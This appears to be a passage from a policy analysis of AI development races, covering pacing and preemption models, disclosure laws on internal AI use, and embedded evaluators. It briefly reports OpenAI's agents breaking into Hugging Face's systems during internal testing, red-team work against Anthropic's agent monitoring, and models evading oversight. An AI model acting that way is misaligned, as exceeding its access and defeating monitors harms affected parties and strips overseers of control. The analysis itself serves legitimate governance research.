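Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational, and that rational firms are all supposed to stop today. Firm A can stop today, keep racing forever, or keep racing until it sees that firm B has stopped. If A waits to see and B never stops, A loses nothing, because it would have raced against such a rival anyway. If B did stop, A's delay puts both firms in more danger.

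| Average detection lag | Stop today | Race until B's stop is visible | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.18 |

If A needs four years to find out whether B has stopped, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so A does better to trust the common date and stop. If A needs only one year, waiting is safe enough to be the better plan. But B reasons the same way, and when both firms wait for proof, neither stops, so neither gets its proof and the race goes on until disaster.

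Detection has to become much faster before it helps again. With an average lag of four months, A can stop first without relying on a common date, because a rational B would follow soon enough to make the risk worth taking. In this example, rational firms can stop together today only if the average lag is longer than about 2.3 years, and one of them can stop first only if the lag is shorter than about seven months. At average lags between these two values, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

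With more trust, the gap disappears. If each firm thinks the other has a 50% chance of being rational, and a stop becomes visible within a month on average, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 0.3%. If the chance that the rival is rational is below 4.7%, A would not stop first even if B could see the stop instantly.

The result depends on every firm knowing the detection lag and on stops being permanent. AI developers have paused and resumed several times in 2026, so a firm that sees its rival stop has to consider how long the stop will last. Fudenberg and Koh point out that when firms can resume, threats to start racing again could prolong races that would otherwise have ended, but could also support earlier stops.

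The assumption that the danger ends when development does also matters. If an advanced model stays dangerous simply because it exists, stopping does not remove the existing danger, so a firm weighs the profit from going further only against the increase in risk. A severe hazard that does not grow gives the firm no reason to stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of development prolongs the race, because firms have less of a future to protect.

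### A race that ends with the first deployment

Both of these models give the rival time to respond, but in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the first firm to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) ends the race. The model is a preemption game like those used to study technology adoption, except that the first mover can cause a disaster for both firms.

Deployment costs *I*, and with probability *π* the AI is safe and worth *V*. The leader receives a share 1 − *S* of that value and the follower receives *S*. With probability 1 − *π* a catastrophe costs each of them *D*, whichever one deployed. The payoffs are

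leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

A firm's expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether it leads or follows, so it does not affect the firm's choice between them. The firm prefers to lead once *V* reaches *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

Suppose that *I* is 10 billion dollars, *D* is 500 billion, *π* is 80% and the winner takes everything. A firm would rather lead than follow once *V* reaches 12.5 billion. But deployment breaks even, after counting the expected cost of a catastrophe, only if *V* is at least 137.5 billion. At any value in between, a firm deploys while expecting to lose money, because it expects to lose even more if its rival deploys. Doubling *D* raises the break-even value to 262.5 billion but leaves the 12.5 billion threshold unchanged. The range between the two, which Tan calls the suicide region, therefore grows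 as the catastrophe gets worse.

The argument requires that if one firm holds back, its rival will deploy at once, with the same chance of catastrophe. If holding back would persuade the rival to do the same, the chance of catastrophe would depend on the firm's choice, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect that choice. In the September model, one firm's restraint can lead the other to hold back, so a higher hazard makes pacing easier. Tan assumes a race already under way in which neither side expects restraint from the other.

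Tan argues that the effect of reliably verifying rivals' progress would depend on how close they are to being able to deploy. A firm that sees its rival is far from deployment can wait until deployment is worthwhile, but once it sees that the rival is close, it may deploy an unsafe system to get in first. Tan does not derive this argument from the payoffs, but it fits the one-shot example, where a known large lead was safe and a known small lead was dangerous. It also fits Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race, in which seeing a rival's progress makes firms stop sooner.

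The September model and Tan's paper thus differ on the effect of visibility near the end of a race, because a response takes time to hurt a rival. If profits flow for years, a firm that sees its rival cheat can make the cheating unprofitable. If the first deployment settles everything, a later response can take nothing from the winner, so the only useful response to a rival's progress is to move before the rival does.

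Tan proposes combining verification with an agreement to share the winner's gains. In the example, giving the follower a quarter of the value would double the trigger from 12.5 to 25 billion. The follower would need a share of about 48% for firms to wait until 262.5 billion, the point at which deployment benefits them jointly. Both sides would also have to believe that the winner would honour the agreement.

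### Threats of sabotage

A rival that catches a firm racing might do more than race in return. Fudenberg and Koh mention that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) and the AI Futures Project (2026) outline how the United States and China could sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres.

In the September model, such a threat would work however late the rival saw progress, because a secret model earns nothing until its release, and the rival could then strike before the cheater had gained from it. But if a secret model benefits its developer at once, the cheater keeps whatever it earns before the rival finds out, so the threat depends on seeing progress in time.

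If sabotage ends the cheater's profits as soon as the rival sees the cheating, pacing survives longer lags in the version of the example where own profit and risk both come at once. At a hazard of 0.8, it survives lags of up to 1.10, compared with 0.17 when the rival can only race in return. At a hazard of 0.4, the threat of racing fails at every lag, but the threat of sabotage works up to a lag of 0.75. A harsher response can therefore make up for some delay in detection. If a secret project could reach a position from which its owner no longer feared sabotage, the rival would have to see it before then for the threat to work.

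The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. Destroying another country's data centre could start a war, and a government that discovered a secret project might prefer to live with it. In that case the threat is not credible, like a firm's threat to give its product away for a year if a competitor enters the market.

Poor visibility also endangers firms and countries that are keeping to an agreement. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A is racing in secret, and would strike if it put the chance above 10%. If B would have seen signs of a secret race 90% of the time, finding none lowers the chance to about 2%, and B leaves A alone. If B would have seen signs only 30% of the time, finding none lowers the chance only to about 15%, and B attacks, although A is most likely doing nothing wrong. B can easily see A's data centres but not what runs on them, so A may have no way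 to show that it has kept to the agreed pace.

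## Disclosure rules and who learns of internal use

Since 2025, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have required AI developers to report on some of their internal use. How this affects a race depends on who can read the reports. Confidential reports to a regulator can improve oversight without turning a silent move into a noisy one, because competitors learn nothing new from them. Competitors can read any report that is made public. A developer might also show competitors one fact, such as that it has kept to an agreed pace, and tell them nothing else.

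### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties on internal use apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, such as a model evading human oversight, and how they review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

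Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. The office must protect the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public-records law. An earlier version of the bill would have required public disclosure of assessments of internal models, but an amendment removed that requirement, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

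A developer must publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for some purpose other than development or evaluation. Anthropic therefore had no duty to publish one on Mythos Preview during the six weeks when only insiders used it.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and indicate whether each arose from internal use. An incident that causes no injury or catastrophe counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around its controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and materially increased catastrophic risk. Pausing a model is not a reportable incident, so a developer that suspends one, as OpenAI did in 2026, does not have to announce it.

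New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its rules on internal use closely follow those in California's SB 53, but the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives officials more control. A developer needs the state's agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule for summaries, and must report an incident within 72 hours. The state may share the summaries with other government bodies, whereas the equivalent power in SB 53 covers incident reports and reports from employees.

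Large developers must also register with New York and give their addresses, main owners and contacts, but they do not have to list their models. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A similar law in Illinois, which also takes effect in 2027, adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

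The EU's duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, cover internal use less clearly. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that these duties begin when a company places a model on the market. But a recital (an explanatory note) in the EU's AI Act treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. On this reading, the act covers most models used internally. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper doubt that this includes AI used to develop commercial models. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* mentions an Apollo memorandum that also gives arguments for including internal use.

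Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must describe to the European AI Office how they have used a model, including in developing other models, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. But this description is part of a detailed report that they owe only for models on the market. If the broader reading of the act is wrong, then for a model that never left the company, the office would see little more than a general safety framework and any serious incidents.

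| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force |
| Does it cover internal use? | Explicitly | Explicitly, if the model has a link to the state | Probably, by interpretation |
| Regular reports | Quarterly risk summary, or on the developer's schedule | Quarterly risk summary, unless the state agrees otherwise | Safety framework, and a model report if the model counts as on the market |
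| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services, which may share them with other agencies | European AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, for signatories of the code |

### What a confidential report changes

Suppose A starts using a new model internally and tells the state about the model's risks at the next quarterly deadline. B learns nothing from this, so its estimate of A's hazard rate and its own best date stay the same. Any effect must come through A, which now has to answer to someone outside the company.

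That effect may be small. The company in an earlier example gained 10 million dollars from each week of internal use. New York's attorney general can seek up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones, so a first penalty would cost this company less than it gains from a day of internal use. The penalties cover failures to publish or report, misleading statements, and breaches of the developer's own framework. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for the framework, so a company can comply while taking large risks.

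Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. More officials could then read them without changing what competitors know, though a leak would become more likely.

If the states published the summaries instead, competitors would learn more, but often not much sooner. Suppose each summary named every model in internal use and appeared on the day it was due. If a developer starts using a model at a random point in a 13-week quarter, competitors wait 6.5 weeks on average for the next summary. If the developer would have announced the model after six weeks, as with Mythos Preview, the summary comes out before the announcement 46% of the time, and the average lag falls from 6 weeks to 4.6. Publication would make much more difference for a model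 that a company keeps internal for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, because the average lag would fall from 26 weeks to 6.5.

### What regulators may still miss

Kwon and Casper argue that current rules leave even regulators poorly informed. The rules in California and New York both refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it, so a developer can decide for itself when experimental use has become extensive.

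Internal models also change constantly, because no customer depends on a stable version. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it daily on the company's code in February and connect it to new tools. By March the model could be far more capable, but the company would owe no additional report if it judged each change too small to matter. The next quarterly summary might mention the changes, but it would contain the company's conclusions without its test data, and the laws give officials no independent way to check those conclusions.

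Officials also have to know that a model exists before they can ask about it. Customers and researchers notice what a released model does, but nobody outside the company sees an internal one. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and models, but they would first need to know which companies to ask. The bill's ban on deploying without approval would not apply to a model that stays inside the company. Employees may be the only people who can report a violation, but Kwon and Casper note that RAISE lacks the whistleblower protections in SB 53.

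They give several reasons why these gaps persist:

- A model that writes code for its successor is part of research and of daily operations, so no simple definition separates the two. Strict rules would burden ordinary experiments, while broad exemptions would create loopholes.
- Companies have real trade secrets, and a regulator that collects detailed information may leak it or have to publish it.
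- Competition rewards fast deployment over security, although an internal model may be the most valuable thing a company could lose to a thief.

Kwon and Casper compare possible remedies without choosing one. Regulators could base a company's duties on what its model does, such as whether it has access to sensitive systems, but they would have to rely on what the company tells them. A limit on the computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but might not reflect how dangerous the model is. Regulators could also demand test data under confidentiality rules like those that already apply to banks and nuclear plants.

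### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that reports on internal use should cover any model that a developer uses for sensitive work, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too.

| Subject | Examples of what to disclose | Costs they name |
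|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and their share of the computing power used to run models inside the company | Reveals research strategy and may push competitors to speed up |
| Usage | Tasks, time spent working without human direction, and the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism |
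| Safety measures | Monitoring, and attempts to defeat it | Shows attackers, and possibly misbehaving models, where the weaknesses are |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how staff can raise concerns | May embarrass the company or discourage it from examining itself closely |

They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The public would get a general summary, and regulators or trusted third parties would get the details in confidence. Developers could delay publishing some facts, such as which family a model belongs to. Delaney and colleagues propose a similar division, with information about defences against disloyal employees in a confidential annex. They would give developers 14 days to update a report after a change that undermines their earlier argument that a model is safe.

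Charnock and colleagues think that most of the drawbacks are manageable, and that greater transparency carries only a minimal risk of intensifying a race. This is plausible for details that only a regulator sees. It is harder to accept for their shortlist of four disclosures, which they expect to bring large benefits with little burden on companies, because one of the four is how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Competitors would learn roughly how large a company's lead is from even a general summary of that gap.

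### When should competitors know?

The strongest reason to inform competitors is that they might then restrain each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, fear of a response keeps a firm at a safe speed only if its rival would notice cheating soon enough. This assumes that both firms prefer pacing to a race, that a late response still hurts the cheater, and that each already expects restraint from the other. News that one firm has paused can help similarly if its competitors would like to stop too.

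Information may also calm a developer that overestimates its rivals. A researcher who can see that nobody else has had the same idea can take longer over it. But this works only if the news is reassuring. OpenAI and Anthropic already know that they have capable rivals, and they might instead learn that one is close to a breakthrough. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race, firms that see a rival's progress stop improving their inventions sooner, and Tan expects developers in a close race to deploy unsafe systems. These arguments assume that the first to move gains something that a later response cannot take away.

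Charnock and colleagues worry in particular about news that a company has shifted computing power to its own AI research, since competitors might do the same. A competitor that already devotes all the computing power it can to research cannot quickly do the same, but it might cut back on safety testing.

Disclosure could also encourage companies to wait for each other. If developers had to publish accidents with new kinds of internal model, each might prefer a competitor to try them first. That depends on whether one company's accidents are informative about another's models, and on whether waiting does little harm. Oil companies could leave a tract undrilled for years and lose little, but an AI developer loses research time every week, so waiting for a competitor's results is probably less tempting. News of pauses creates a different risk, because a company may wait for proof that its rival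 has stopped instead of stopping on a shared date. As in Fudenberg and Koh's example, this happens only if the companies have little trust in each other and news travels neither very fast nor very slowly.

Charnock and colleagues describe how information about competitors' safety practices could encourage or discourage better safeguards. A developer that sees a competitor's better safeguards may want to match them to keep a reputation for being careful, or it may point to a competitor with worse safeguards and argue that its own are good enough. The first effect requires customers, staff or regulators who reward the safest company, while the second is more likely if they only check whether a company is worse than its peers.

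### Evaluators inside the company

Competitors need less information to hold each other to an agreement than to measure each other's lead. Independent evaluators could in principle report whether a developer is complying without revealing its lead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements in which evaluators work in a developer's offices with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's.

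In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. The evaluators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR also assessed the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all let it work with their strongest internal models, according to the paper on disclosure by Charnock and colleagues.

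In September Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to having embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators employee-like access too. Both commitments are voluntary, so either company could restrict access later. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously, agree their rights of access in advance and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information from the report but not unfavourable findings.

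Evaluators on site may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away and requiring a waiting period after they leave, presumably before they could work for a competitor. Developers also risk legal trouble if evaluators find wrongdoing, and their staff must spend time on the assessment.

These assessments are mainly meant to check safeguards, but the same paper suggests that they could later cover commitments on pacing. An evaluator could then tell competitors whether a developer had kept to the agreed speed without revealing what its models can do. Quarterly reports would be too slow for this. If a developer broke the agreement at a random time, the breach would go unreported for 6.5 weeks on average, even if the evaluator noticed at once. In the version of the pacing example where secret models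 also speed up research, pacing at a hazard of 0.8 survived only if the lag was no more than about three weeks. The evaluator could instead report any breach immediately, which would reveal little else.

Competitors would also have to trust that evaluators have enough access. If a developer could run a project in a part of the company that evaluators never visit, a clean report would be weak evidence of restraint. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded evaluators, but a developer that keeps to an agreed pace would still have to guess what companies without evaluators are doing.
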